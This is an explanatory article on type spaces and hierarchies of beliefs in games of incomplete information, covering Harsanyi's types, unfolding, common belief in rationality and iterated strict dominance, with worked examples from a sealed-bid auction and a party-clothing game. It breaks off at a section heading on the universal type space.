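# Type spaces and players' hierarchies of beliefs about utilities

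## Games in which players do not know each other's utilities

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on the choices of several people. A basic game has a set of players, the choices open to each, and a utility function for each player. The utility function gives every combination of choices a number, which is higher for results the player likes better. Type spaces are used to study games in which players do not know one another's utility functions. Each player then has beliefs about the others' utilities, beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on without end. Game theorists call this sequence a hierarchy of beliefs, and a type is a single label meant to represent it. The economist John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967, and in 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a space that contains all of them. Much of the theory since then concerns how well types match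 the hierarchies they are meant to represent.

### A bidder and a rival

Ann and Bob each submit one sealed bid for a painting. They may bid 2 or 6. The higher bid wins, the winner pays the amount of the winning bid, and a coin toss decides a tie. The painting is worth either 4 or 8 to each of them, and each knows only his or her own value. Winning brings a utility of value minus price, and losing brings 0. Averaging over the coin toss gives these utilities:

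| | Rival bids 2 | Rival bids 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Value 8, bid 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Value 8, bid 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Value 4, bid 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value 4, bid 6 | −2 | −1 |

A bidder with value 4 should bid 2 whatever the rival does, while a bidder with value 8 does best to match the rival's bid. Suppose Ann's value is 8 and she believes Bob will bid 2 with probability p. Bidding 2 earns her 3p on average and bidding 6 earns her 2p + (1 − p), so bidding 2 is better exactly when p is above 1/2.

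If Ann thinks Bob's value is probably 4, she can bid 2 without considering his beliefs. If she gives that value only probability 1/4, she has to work out what Bob would bid with a value of 8, when he would face the same problem as she does. If he thinks her value is probably 4, he will bid 2. Ann then expects him to bid 2 whichever value he has, so she should bid 2 as well. If he also gives the value 4 only probability 1/4, his bid depends on what he thinks she believes about his value, and Ann has to form a view about that. Each time a belief in this sequence makes 8 the more likely value, Ann has to consider a belief one order higher.

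Beliefs about values, even infinitely many of them, do not always determine Ann's bid. If the probability is 1/4 at every order, she can justify a bid of 2 by expecting a high-value Bob to bid 2, and a bid of 6 by expecting him to bid 6. Ann may therefore need beliefs about Bob's choices too. For this reason, theorists allow the lowest-level beliefs to be about the players' utility functions, their choices, or both, and call whatever these beliefs are about the basic uncertainty, written S.

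*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) describes the regress of expectations for two players who each know their own payoff function, where payoffs are amounts of utility. Player 1's first-order expectation is a probability distribution over the payoff functions player 2 might have. Player 1's second-order expectation is a distribution over the first-order expectations player 2 might have, and each later order is a distribution over player 2's possible expectations of the order below. With n players, each player forms n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones, so in a four-player game each player forms three and then nine.

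Theorists have since changed one detail of this scheme, so that a second-order belief now covers S and the others' beliefs about S jointly. In the auction, Ann gains little from knowing separately that Bob's value is probably 8 and that he probably takes her value to be 4. She needs the probability that Bob holds that opinion of her if his value is 8, because she is uncertain only about his bid, which depends on both his value and his opinion of hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives the corresponding reason for beliefs about choices: one can judge how likely another player is to choose rationally only by pairing that player's choices with the beliefs behind them.

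### Expected utility and best replies

A game with incomplete information can be defined without beliefs. In *Incomplete Information and Iterated Strict Dominance*, Bach and Perea use only a finite set of players, a finite set Cᵢ of choices for each player i, and a finite set Uᵢ of utility functions that player i might have. Complete information is the special case in which every Uᵢ has a single member. Whether information is complete does not depend on whether players see each other's moves. A player who knows all the rules and utilities but has not seen an opponent's last move has complete but *imperfect* information, a distinction that Harsanyi's proposal relies on.

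Beliefs enter when a player has to choose. Let b(d) be the probability that a player gives to the others' making the combination of choices d. The expected utility of the player's own choice c is then

v(c) = Σ b(d) · u(c, d),

where the sum runs over all combinations d. A choice is a best reply to the belief b, or optimal for it, if no other choice has a higher expected utility.

Bach and Perea illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who are choosing what colour to wear to a party. Each gets a utility of 3 for wearing their favourite colour, 2 for the next and 1 for the last, but 0 if both wear the same colour. Alice ranks blue over red over yellow. She can't remember whether Bob ranks red over yellow over blue or yellow over blue over red, so his set of utility functions has two members and hers has one. If she believes Bob will wear blue with probability 0.6 and red or yellow with probability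 0.2 each, her expected utility is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from blue, 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 from red and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 from yellow, so red is her best reply. If she instead assigns probability 0.2 to blue and 0.4 to each of the others, blue is best, with an expected utility of 2.4.

Alice can choose a colour without assigning probabilities to Bob's two rankings. Yellow is never a best reply for her, because it gives her a utility of at most 1, while choosing blue with probability 0.4 and red with probability 0.6 gives her an expected utility of at least 1.2 whatever Bob wears. By the same kind of argument, Bob never wears the colour he ranks last, whichever ranking he has. If he foresees that Alice won't wear yellow, then under his yellow-first ranking yellow guarantees him 3, so he won't wear blue under that ranking either. Since Bob won't wear blue under either ranking, Alice can be certain of getting 3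 by wearing it. This reasoning requires her to believe that Bob chooses optimally and that he believes she does too. When such beliefs continue through all orders, theorists call this common belief in rationality.

So the regress does not matter in every game. In the auction, however, the same reasoning stops after one step. It rules out the bid of 6 for a bidder with value 4, but a bidder with value 8 can still justify either bid.

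### Harsanyi's attribute vector

Harsanyi thought the infinite sequences could be modeled. Doing so involves probability distributions over spaces of functions, which raise technical difficulties, but he credited Robert Aumann with having shown how to overcome these. He objected that any model built on the sequences would remain "extremely complicated and cumbersome", and he thought this was the main reason the theory of incomplete information had made so little progress. He wanted a model that avoided the sequences entirely.

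Harsanyi first reduced every kind of uncertainty about a game to uncertainty about payoffs. Players may not know what physical outcome a combination of choices produces, or how much someone values an outcome. A payoff function depends on both, so a player who is unsure of either is unsure of the payoff function. Players may also not know which choices are open to someone. Harsanyi modeled an unavailable choice as an available one with a payoff so low that the player would never make it. An army unsure how many guns the enemy has can then be treated as unsure about the enemy's payoff from firing a given number of them. Uncertainty about whether an opponent has heard some piece of news can be handled the same way, because only an informed opponent can make a choice depend on the news.

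Representing an unavailable choice as one with a very low payoff can change the game, because a foolish player might still make that choice. Stuart and Hu (2002), in *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation*, showed that without common belief in rationality the transformed game need not have the same implications as the original. They also found a way to preserve those implications, using a model of beliefs due to Aumann and Adam Brandenburger. The issue hardly arises for someone who studies only rational players, but it matters to anyone studying players who doubt each other's rationality.

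Once only the payoffs were uncertain, Harsanyi sorted the unknown parameters by who knows them. Each player averages over the parameters that nobody knows, using his or her own probabilities, which leaves expected payoffs that no longer depend on them. For each player i, the vector aᵢ contains what i knows about the payoff functions that some others do not. The vector bᵢ contains the features of i's own probability distribution that others do not know. Together they form the attribute vector cᵢ = (aᵢ, bᵢ), and each of its possible values is a possible type of player i.

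Two functions complete the description. Vᵢ gives player i's payoff from all players' choices and attribute vectors. Rᵢ gives, for each value of cᵢ, a probability distribution over the other players' attribute vectors. In the model, all players know the form of these functions. Each player also knows their own type but, in general, not the types of the others.

Ann has one probability distribution over Bob's possible attribute vectors, and Bob's function R maps each of those vectors to a distribution over hers. Together, these determine what she believes about his beliefs and all her higher-order beliefs, so nobody has to write out the infinite sequence. Theorists call the step-by-step recovery of the hierarchy from a type *unfolding*. In the auction, two types of Ann may share the value 8 and the same odds on Bob's value, yet bid differently because they give different probabilities to Bob's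 types.

Harsanyi's example was a pair of firms competing on price. Neither knows the other's costs and financial resources, and neither knows how much the other has found out about its own. A firm's attribute vector records its costs, its resources and its information about the competitor. The situation can be modeled as a larger game in which both vectors are drawn at random before the firms act, and each firm sees only its own. If both firms know the probabilities of the draw, they know the rules of this larger game completely and lack only some information about an earlier move. This turns incomplete information into imperfect information, which game theorists already knew how to handle. Harsanyi also described the draw as selecting the players themselves from populations of different types. Reinhard Selten suggested to him a version in which every type is a separate player and, after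 all have chosen, a lottery determines who actually plays.

The lottery requires a common prior, a single distribution from which all the players' beliefs follow by conditioning. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, called games with a common prior consistent and those without one inconsistent, but types can be defined in both.

The whole construction describes the game as one player sees it. Harsanyi called this player j and repeatedly described parameters as known or unknown "in player j's opinion". He claimed only that the original game and the lottery game are equivalent for j. Another player might start from different functions V and R and so face a different game. Bach and Perea likewise place all their conditions on the beliefs of a single reasoner. On this reading, Ann's hierarchy contains only her own beliefs, and the theory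 of her choice does not require her to be right about what Bob thinks.

The use of the term "type" has shifted a little since 1967. An attribute vector combines what a player wants with what the player believes, but many later authors keep the two separate. In Bach and Perea's models, a type represents only a player's state of mind, and the utility function is separate.

A list of types can also be hard to write down. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2007), in *Interactive epistemology in games with payoff uncertainty*, consider a game with three possible pairs of payoff functions, where player 1 knows the true pair and player 2 does not. If everyone knows that player 2 assigns the three pairs probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, player 2 needs only one type. If player 1 is unsure of those probabilities, player 2 needs a type for each belief player 2 might hold. If player 2 is also unsure what player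 1 thinks about those beliefs, player 1 needs more types too, and so on. Applied economists usually make assumptions that stop this process early. Battigalli and Siniscalchi find that troubling, because equilibria of these games can be very sensitive to high-order beliefs, which modellers have little basis for specifying.

### Measures, marginals and well-behaved spaces

A probability measure on a set X assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to subsets of X. X itself gets 1, and the union of any finite or infinite sequence of non-overlapping subsets gets the sum of their numbers. Δ(X) denotes the set of all probability measures on X. If X = {4, 8}, a probability measure is determined by one number q, the probability of 4.

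When a measure covers two things at once, adding up over one of them leaves the marginal on the other. Suppose Ann believes the following about Bob:

| | Bob bids 2 | Bob bids 6 | Marginal on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's value is 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bob's value is 8 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Marginal on bids | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

Her expected utility depends only on the marginal distribution over bids. If her value is 8, a bid of 2 earns her an expected 3 × 0.70 = 2.1, and a bid of 6 earns 2 × 0.70 + 1 × 0.30 = 1.7.

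The subsets that receive a probability are called measurable sets. They form a sigma-field, which is a collection that contains X, the complement of each set in it, and the union of any list of sets in it. For values 4, 6 and 8, the empty set, {4}, {6, 8} and the whole set form a sigma-field. A measure on it gives the probability that the value exceeds 5, but not the probability that it is 6. On a finite set, one can allow every subset. But even games with finitely many choices and utility functions need more than this, because players have beliefs about beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Δ(X) is uncountably infinite even when X is finite, provided X has at least two elements. Bob's belief about Ann's value is a number q between 0 and 1, and Ann's second-order belief is a probability measure on that interval. If she spreads probability evenly, "q is above 1/2" has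 probability 1/2 and each single value of q has probability 0. Under the usual axioms of set theory, no measure that gives shifted copies of a set the same probability can be defined on every subset of the interval. The standard remedy is to use the Borel sigma-field, the smallest one that contains all the open intervals.

Two further properties describe spaces on which measures behave well. A space with a notion of distance is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes its endpoints. Without them it isn't, since 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approach 0, which is missing. A Polish space is, in Battigalli and Siniscalchi's wording, "separable and completely metrizable". Separable means that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. Completely metrizable means that some distance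 yields the same convergent sequences as the original one and gives a limit in the space to every sequence whose members eventually all lie arbitrarily close to one another. The real line is Polish but not compact. The rational numbers are not Polish, because 3, 3.1, 3.14 and so on approach π, which is not rational, and no other distance with the same convergent sequences removes all such gaps.

A sequence of measures converges weakly to a measure if the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under that measure. For example, certainty that a value is 8 + 1/n converges to certainty that it is 8 as n grows. With this notion of convergence, Δ(X) is compact if X is a compact metric space and Polish if X is Polish. Products of two such spaces keep these properties. So if the set of values is {4, 8}, the space of beliefs about values is compact, as is the space of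 beliefs about both values and those beliefs, and so on at every finite order.

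## How a type encodes beliefs about utilities and choices

Later authors kept Harsanyi's function R, which gives each type a belief about the others' types, and stated separately what the basic uncertainty is. For two players, Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, starts from two sets. S₂ contains the possible facts about player 2 that player 1 does not know, and S₁ contains the possible facts about player 1 that player 2 does not know. A type space adds a set of types for each player, T₁ and T₂, and two maps:

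g₁ : T₁ → Δ(S₂ × T₂)

g₂ : T₂ → Δ(S₁ × T₁)

Each type of player 1 therefore has exactly one probability measure over pairs of an element of S₂ and a type of player 2. A table of numbers is enough to specify these measures when the type space is finite. For infinite type spaces, Siniscalchi also requires the sets to be Polish and the maps to be continuous.

In Siniscalchi's example, S₁ and S₂ both have the elements a and b, and each player has two types. The letters can stand for any two utility functions. In the auction for the painting, let a be the utility function of a bidder with value 4 and b that of a bidder with value 8, and let Ann be player 1 and Bob player 2. Ann's types have these beliefs about Bob's utility function and type:

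| Ann's type | (a, t₂) | (a, t₂′) | (b, t₂) | (b, t₂′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t₁′ | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

Bob's types have these beliefs about Ann's:

| Bob's type | (a, t₁) | (a, t₁′) | (b, t₁) | (b, t₁′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| t₂′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Beliefs about beliefs appear only in the unfolding, not in either table, because every pair contains a type and that type has its own row.

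### Unfolding a type

A player's first-order belief is the marginal of the type's measure on the other player's utility functions. To find it, add up over the other player's types:

h¹(t)(s) = Σ g(t)(s, t*)

Here t is the player's own type, s is a utility function of the other player, and the sum runs over all types t* of the other player. If Ann's type is t₁, she is certain that Bob has utility function a. If it is t₁′, she assigns probability 0.3 to a and 0.7 to b. If Bob's type is t₂, he assigns probability 1/2 to each of Ann's utility functions. If it is t₂′, he is certain that she has b.

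For the second-order belief, replace each type of the other player by the first-order belief just calculated. Ann's type t₁ puts probability 1 on (a, t₂), and Bob's first-order belief under t₂ is half and half. For the third order, replace t₂ by Bob's first-order and second-order beliefs together. This gives the first three orders for t₁:

| Order | Ann's belief if her type is t₁ |
|---|---|
| 1 | Bob has a. |
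| 2 | Bob has a, and he gives her having a and her having b probability 1/2 each. |
| 3 | As in order 2, and Bob gives probability 1/2 to each of two cases: she has a and gives b probability 0.7 as his utility function, or she has b and is certain that he has a. |

Ann believes with probability 1 that Bob values the painting at 4. She is also certain that he can't tell whether she has a low value and thinks his is probably high, or has a high value and is sure his is low.

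The type t₂′ first affects Ann's beliefs at the fourth order. Bob believes that if Ann has a, her type is t₁′. That type is certain that Bob's type is t₂′, which in turn is certain that she has b. So Ann is certain that Bob gives probability 1/2 to the event that she has a and is certain that he is certain she has b. She therefore believes that Bob allows that she may be wrong about him. The tables permit such mistakes at any order.

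Bach and Perea (2023), in *Structure-preserving transformations of epistemic models*, write out the general rule for finite type spaces in which S is the opponents' choices. For two players and any finite S it reads

hᵏ⁺¹(t)(s, μ¹, …, μᵏ) = Σ g(t)(s, t*),

where the sum now runs only over those types t* whose first k orders of belief are μ¹, …, μᵏ. The rule therefore adds together the probabilities of types that agree up to order k. In Siniscalchi's table all types of a player already differ in their first-order beliefs, so there is nothing to add together after the first step. In an infinite type space, the probability of a set of pairs (s, t*) takes the place of the sum.

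These beliefs are defined on spaces that grow quickly with each order. Ann's first-order belief is in Δ(S₂), her second-order belief is in Δ(S₂ × Δ(S₁)), and her third-order belief is in Δ(S₂ × Δ(S₁) × Δ(S₁ × Δ(S₂))). Unfolding a type always gives a coherent hierarchy, meaning that each higher-order belief has the lower-order ones as marginals.

### Why second-order beliefs are joint

Describing Ann's beliefs about Bob's utility function separately from her beliefs about his beliefs would not show how she pairs the two. *Epistemic Game Theory* (Dekel and Siniscalchi, 2015) gives an example in which the pairing matters. Two players each choose H or T, and both want their choices to match. Player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to choose H or T. Player 1 also thinks player 2 is equally likely to be certain that player 1 will choose H or certain that player 1 will choose T. Player 1 could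 hold both beliefs while being certain that player 2 is rational, because he always chooses what he expects player 1 to choose, or while being certain that player 2 is irrational, because he always chooses the opposite.

The same problem arises when S contains only utilities. Under t₂, Bob believes that Ann's type is t₁′ if her value is a and t₁ if it is b. Another type, t₂*, reverses this pairing, with probability 1/2 on (a, t₁) and 1/2 on (b, t₁′). Bob has the same belief about Ann's value under both types, and the same belief about her first-order belief, but he should expect different bids.

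Suppose he thinks that Ann chooses optimally and that she expects the same of him. Under t₂, he reasons that she bids 2 if her value is 4. If her value is 8, she is sure that his is 4, so she expects him to bid 2 and bids 2 herself. He is therefore certain that she will bid 2. If his own value is 8, bidding 2 earns him 3, while bidding 6 earns him 2.

Under t₂*, a high-value Ann gives probability 0.7 to Bob's value being 8. If she expects a high-value Bob to bid 6, a bid of 2 earns her an expected 0.9 and a bid of 6 earns 1.3, so she bids 6. Bob now gives her two bids equal probability, and both of his bids earn him an expected 1.5 if his value is 8. A bid of 6 is therefore a best reply under t₂*, although it was a mistake under t₂.

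### What the beliefs are about

The definition of a type space does not fix S, and theorists have chosen it differently. Mertens and Zamir's construction covers the case in which S contains only what determines utilities. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalization and Incomplete Information*, draw on it for the result that every coherent hierarchy of beliefs about such facts can be represented by some type. A type space of this kind does not specify what anyone chooses. In the auction, Bob's type t₂′ is certain that Ann's value is 8 and her type is t₁′, but Ann could still make either bid. The theorist has to add a rule for each player that gives a choice for every combination of utility function and type. Usually these rules form a Bayesian equilibrium, in which every such choice is a best reply to the other players' rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, players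 in such a game never consider that an opponent might choose irrationally, although Harsanyi's formalism does not itself rule this out.

Another tradition lets players have beliefs about choices. In *On solutions of Bayesian games*, Böge and Eisele (1979) gave an axiomatic treatment of Böge's earlier theory, built on what they called a "system of complete reflections". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a paper Böge wrote with Armbruster that year is arguably the earliest work in epistemic game theory, the field that derives players' choices from assumptions about their beliefs and rationality. The Heidelberg manuscripts that Böge and Eisele cite go back to 1971, and two have "games with unknown utility functions" in their German titles, so this group seems to have started from the same problem as Harsanyi. In *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, Tan and Werlang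 (1988) later put choices at the bottom of the hierarchy, so that players are uncertain about the others' choices, about the others' beliefs about choices, and so on.

When S includes the players' choices, a player can doubt an opponent's rationality, and the strength of that doubt can be calculated. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia can be recast as a choice between two meeting places. Ann and Bob get 3 each if they meet at the café, 1 each if they meet at the station, and 0 if they miss each other. Bob has two types: a confident type, who is certain that Ann will go to the café, and a doubtful type, who thinks she will go there with probability 0.2. Ann has only one type. She assigns probability 0.5 to Bob being confident and going to the café, 0.4 to his being doubtful and going to the café, and 0.1 to his being doubtful and going to the station. The confident Bob should go to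 the café. The doubtful Bob should go to the station, because he expects 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 there and only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 at the café. Ann therefore believes with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 that Bob chooses optimally.

That calculation uses Bob's utilities, which both players know. If they didn't, S would have to contain both choices and utilities, as it does in Bach and Perea's models.

| S contains | Example | What is needed to judge whether an opponent chooses optimally |
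|---|---|---|
| Utilities | Mertens and Zamir | A rule that gives each type's choice |
| Choices | Tan and Werlang | Utility functions that everyone knows |
| Choices and utilities | Bach and Perea | Nothing further |

One can unfold a type of the last kind and ignore the choices at every order to get a hierarchy of beliefs about utilities alone. Dekel and Siniscalchi do this with a type that gives two payoff states, θ₁ and θ₂, probability 1/2 each and is certain of the opponent's choice. The type believes that the opponent finds the two states equally likely if the state is θ₁, and gives θ₁ probability 1/3 if the state is θ₂. These probabilities are the type's second-order belief about payoffs, whatever the players do. Without further assumptions, a hierarchy about utilities does not determine one about choices.

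### A player's own utility function

Ann's own utility function appears only in Bob's rows of Siniscalchi's table, as something he is uncertain about. It is separate from her type, so either a or b can go with either of her types. By contrast, Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe a type in Harsanyi's sense as a combination of a payoff type, which is private information such as a valuation or a cost, and an epistemic type, which determines the hierarchy of beliefs. In the auction, Ann would then have four types: (a, t₁), (b, t₁), (a, t₁′) and (b, t₁′).

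If all four combinations are available, the difference is only in notation. But Battigalli and Siniscalchi observe that in the vast majority of applications each payoff type has exactly one Harsanyi type, so a player's utility function determines the player's entire hierarchy. Bob's type t₂ fits this pattern because it pairs a with t₁′ and b with t₁, but his type t₂′ doesn't, because it pairs b with t₁′.

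Under this arrangement a player without private information has a single type, so the other players know that player's whole hierarchy. In a Bayesian equilibrium, everyone also knows what each payoff type will choose. Battigalli and Siniscalchi think this leaves too little uncertainty about behaviour. They suggest that bidders in auction experiments may depart from the standard predictions partly because they are unsure what the others will do. Keeping utility functions separate from types makes it harder to introduce such a restriction by accident.

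Bach and Perea also keep the two separate. They assume that players know their own utility functions, though one could relax this by letting players have beliefs about those functions too. A type doesn't determine the player's own choice either. Dekel and Siniscalchi contrast this with a popular kind of model, due to Aumann, that assigns each type a strategy and so restricts what a player with given beliefs can do. They also leave out players' beliefs about their own choices, because they think a theory should use only beliefs that an observer could in principle find out by offering bets. A bet with Ann about what Bob will do can reveal her belief about him, but a bet about her own choice gives her a reason to change it.

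### Common belief in rationality

Bach and Perea's epistemic model adds types to their belief-free game, with its finite sets of choices Cᵢ and utility functions Uᵢ. It has a finite set of types Tᵢ for each player and a map

gᵢ : Tᵢ → Δ(C₋ᵢ × T₋ᵢ × U₋ᵢ),

where −i stands for all players except i. Each type thus has a joint belief about what the others choose, what they believe and what they want. A choice is optimal for a type t and a utility function u if it is a best reply, under u, to the marginal of t's belief on the others' choices.

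A type believes in the others' rationality if it gives positive probability only to combinations in which every opponent's choice is optimal for that opponent's type and utility function. Bach and Perea call this 1-fold belief in rationality. For k above 1, a type has k-fold belief in rationality if it gives positive probability only to opponents' types with (k − 1)-fold belief. A type with k-fold belief for every k has common belief in rationality.

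In one example, the same type can make different choices depending on the utility function. Call two of Alice's choices up and down, and two of Bob's left and right. (Each also has a third choice, which is never optimal.) Alice's type is certain that Bob will go left. With her first utility function, she then gets 3 from up and 2 from down, so she goes up. With her second, she gets 1 from up and 2 from down, so she goes down.

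Bob's type, as Alice sees him, gives each of these two cases probability 1/2. Under the utility function she ascribes to him, left gives him a utility of 1 if she goes up and 3 if she goes down, so his expected utility is 2. Right gives him 2 and 1, for an expected utility of 1.5, so left, the choice she expects from him, is optimal. Each type considers only the other possible and believes that the other chooses optimally, so both have common belief in rationality.

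Another type of Alice fails at the first step. She is certain that Bob will go right, that he expects her to go up, and that his utility function gives him 3 for left and 2 for right when she goes up.

Common belief in rationality restricts a player's beliefs but not their own choice, so Dekel and Siniscalchi usually assume the player's own rationality separately. Bach and Perea build it into their definition of a rational choice. A choice c is rational for a utility function u under common belief in rationality if *some* epistemic model contains a type that has common belief in rationality and for which c is optimal given u.

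### From rationalizability to the clothing game

Applying this definition directly would require searching through all possible epistemic models. Games of complete information have long had a shortcut, which starts with all choices and keeps those that are best replies to some belief about the other players' choices. This step is then repeated, with beliefs restricted to the remaining choices, until no more choices are eliminated. The surviving choices are the rationalizable ones.

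B. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce proposed this idea independently in 1984. They allowed only beliefs that treat different opponents' choices as statistically independent, whereas the version Dekel and Siniscalchi use allows any correlation. Tan and Werlang related how much players know about one another's rationality to how far they can take the successive elimination.

A choice is strictly dominated if another choice, or a random mixture of choices, gives a higher expected utility whatever the opponents do. By Pearce's lemma, a choice in a finite two-player game is strictly dominated exactly when it is not optimal for any belief. One can therefore find the rationalizable choices without considering beliefs, by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated choices. The same holds with more players if beliefs may be correlated.

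Bach and Perea extend this procedure to incomplete information and call the result generalized iterated strict dominance. They set up a separate decision problem for each utility function of each player. In each decision problem, every round first deletes any opponent's choice that earlier rounds have ruled out under *every* utility function of that opponent. It then deletes the player's own choices that are strictly dominated given the opponents' remaining choices.

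The clothing game has three decision problems, one for Alice and two for Bob, who either ranks red first (red, yellow, blue) or yellow first (yellow, blue, red). These are the utilities:

| Player and own colour | Other wears blue | Other wears red | Other wears yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, blue | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Alice, red | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Alice, yellow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob (red first), blue | 0 | 1 | 1 |
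| Bob (red first), red | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bob (red first), yellow | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bob (yellow first), blue | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob (yellow first), red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob (yellow first), yellow | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In round 1, the earlier mixture of the two favourite colours dominates the least favourite colour in each problem. This eliminates yellow for Alice, blue for the Bob who ranks red first, and red for the Bob who ranks yellow first.

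**Round 2.** Alice has only one utility function, so yellow is removed from the colours she might wear in both of Bob's problems. For the yellow-first Bob, yellow now dominates blue, so blue is eliminated. The red-first Bob keeps both red and yellow, since red is better against blue and yellow is better against red. Alice must still allow for all three of Bob's colours, because each survived round 1 under at least one of his utility functions.

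**Round 3.** Blue has now dropped out under both of Bob's utility functions. Wearing blue therefore guarantees Alice 3, and she loses red.

**Round 4.** Bob now faces only blue. The red-first Bob gets 3 from red and 2 from yellow, and loses yellow.

| After round | Alice | Bob (red first) | Bob (yellow first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue, red | red, yellow | blue, yellow |
| 2 | blue, red | red, yellow | yellow |
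| 3 | blue | red, yellow | yellow |
| 4 | blue | red | yellow |

So Alice wears blue, and Bob wears his favourite colour under either ranking. In any finite game the procedure stops after finitely many rounds and leaves every player at least one choice for each utility function. The order of deletion does not affect the result, because a dominated choice stays dominated when the opponents have fewer choices.

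### Types behind the result

An epistemic model with one type for each player supports this result. Alice's type assigns probability 0.6 to Bob wearing red and having the red-first utility function, and 0.4 to him wearing yellow and having the yellow-first one. In both cases Bob has the same type, his only one, which assigns probability 1 to Alice wearing blue and having her actual utility function.

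Alice expects 3 from blue, since Bob never wears it. Red gives her 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and yellow gives her 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so blue is optimal. Bob is certain that she wears blue. If he ranks red first, he gets 3 from red, 2 from yellow and 0 from blue. If he ranks yellow first, he gets 3 from yellow, 1 from red and 0 from blue. So every choice that either player considers possible for the other is optimal. Each type considers only the other type possible, so both types have common belief in rationality. The split between 0.6 and 0.4 is arbitrary, as blue gives Alice 3 under any split.

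Red is not optimal for any type of this kind, but it is optimal for a type with less demanding beliefs. Suppose Alice is certain that Bob ranks yellow first but will wear blue because he is certain that she will wear yellow. Red then gives her a utility of 2, yellow 1 and blue 0, so red is optimal. Blue is also optimal for Bob under the belief she ascribes to him, since it gives him 2, red 1 and yellow 0. She therefore has 1-fold belief in rationality. She doesn't have 2-fold belief, because she believes Bob is certain she will wear yellow, which is never optimal for her. This matches the procedure, in which red survives round 2 but not round 3.

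Bach and Perea prove that this agreement is general. A choice survives the whole procedure for a given utility function if and only if it is rational for that utility function under common belief in rationality. For the "if" direction, take a type with common belief in rationality and a choice that is optimal for it. Every opponent's choice that this type considers possible is optimal for some type with common belief in rationality. If all such choices have survived k rounds, the type's belief concerns only choices that are still available after k rounds. By Pearce's lemma, the choice that is optimal for this belief also survives round k + 1. Since every choice is available at the start, it follows by induction that no such choice is ever eliminated.

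For the other direction, Bach and Perea construct the types. Again by Pearce's lemma, each surviving choice is optimal, under its utility function, for some belief about the opponents' surviving choices. They match every opponent's choice in that belief with a utility function under which it survived. Then they create one type for each surviving pair of choice and utility function. Each of these types believes that its opponents choose optimally and considers only opponents' types from the same construction possible, so they all have common belief in rationality.

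The construction can use any utility functions, so the theorem is about what players can do when nothing limits their beliefs about utilities. The theorem also depends on being able to choose the epistemic model. Within a given type space, common belief in rationality can rule out more choices. In the auction, for example, the procedure leaves a high-value bidder with both bids. But if the type space has only one type for each player, and each type is certain that the other player has value 8 and bids 2, then both types have common belief in rationality and their only optimal bid is 2. For complete information, Dekel and Siniscalchi prove that a small type space may yield only some of the rationalizable choices, while one that includes every possible belief yields all of them and no others.

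### Holding beliefs about utilities fixed

An analyst may have good reason to assume particular beliefs about utilities, for example if the bidders have seen the same statistics on what collectors pay. Unlike generalized iterated strict dominance, several other solution concepts can take such information into account. Interim correlated rationalizability, for instance, fixes each player's entire hierarchy of beliefs about utilities, leaving open only the players' beliefs about choices, and then removes choices that are not best replies.

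Siniscalchi's table shows how much this can matter in the auction. When the four types' beliefs about values are fixed, the bids that a bidder with value 8 can make under common belief in rationality depend on the bidder's type. If Ann's type is t₁, she is certain that Bob's value is 4 and must bid 2. If Bob's type is t₂, he must also bid 2, by the reasoning about paired beliefs above. A bidder of type t₁′ or t₂′ can bid 2 or 6, because both players can expect a high-value rival to bid 2, or both can expect a bid of 6. The procedure without fixed beliefs allows both bids because some hierarchies do.

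Bach and Perea point out that applying interim correlated rationalizability to every possible hierarchy of beliefs about utilities, and combining the results, gives the same outcome as their procedure. In the clothing game, only one choice survives for each utility function, so fixing the hierarchy doesn't change which choices survive.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi's Δ-rationalizability is less demanding. The analyst specifies a set Δ of permitted first-order beliefs, which may concern utilities, choices or both, and repeatedly removes choices that are not best replies to any permitted belief about what remains. Suppose every bidder gives probability at least 0.6 to the rival's value being 4. The first round removes the bid of 6 for value 4. A bidder with value 8 then expects a bid of 2 with probability at least 0.6, so the second round removes the bid of 6 for value 8 too. The analyst need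 not specify what Ann thinks about Bob's estimate of her value, except that it meets the same restriction. Without restrictions, the procedure again gives the same result as Bach and Perea's.

For games in which all players move once and simultaneously, Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that the Δ-rationalizable outcomes are exactly those that occur in some Bayesian equilibrium of some type space compatible with Δ. An analyst who wants predictions that don't depend on the choice of type space can therefore use Δ-rationalizability without specifying one. *Correct and Symmetric Beliefs with Incomplete Information* (Perea, 2025) derives Bayesian equilibrium from common belief in rationality and a symmetry condition on the belief hierarchy. It also considers players whose beliefs about the others' utility functions are given in advance.

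The better approach depends on what the analyst knows. Fixing a whole hierarchy gives sharper predictions. In the auction, a high-value Bob has only one possible bid under t₂, but that bid depends on which of Ann's beliefs he pairs with which of her values. Few analysts could defend such a detailed assumption about real bidders. A bound on first-order beliefs is easier to support with evidence, and in this auction it is enough to determine every bid.

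## Coherent hierarchies and the universal type space

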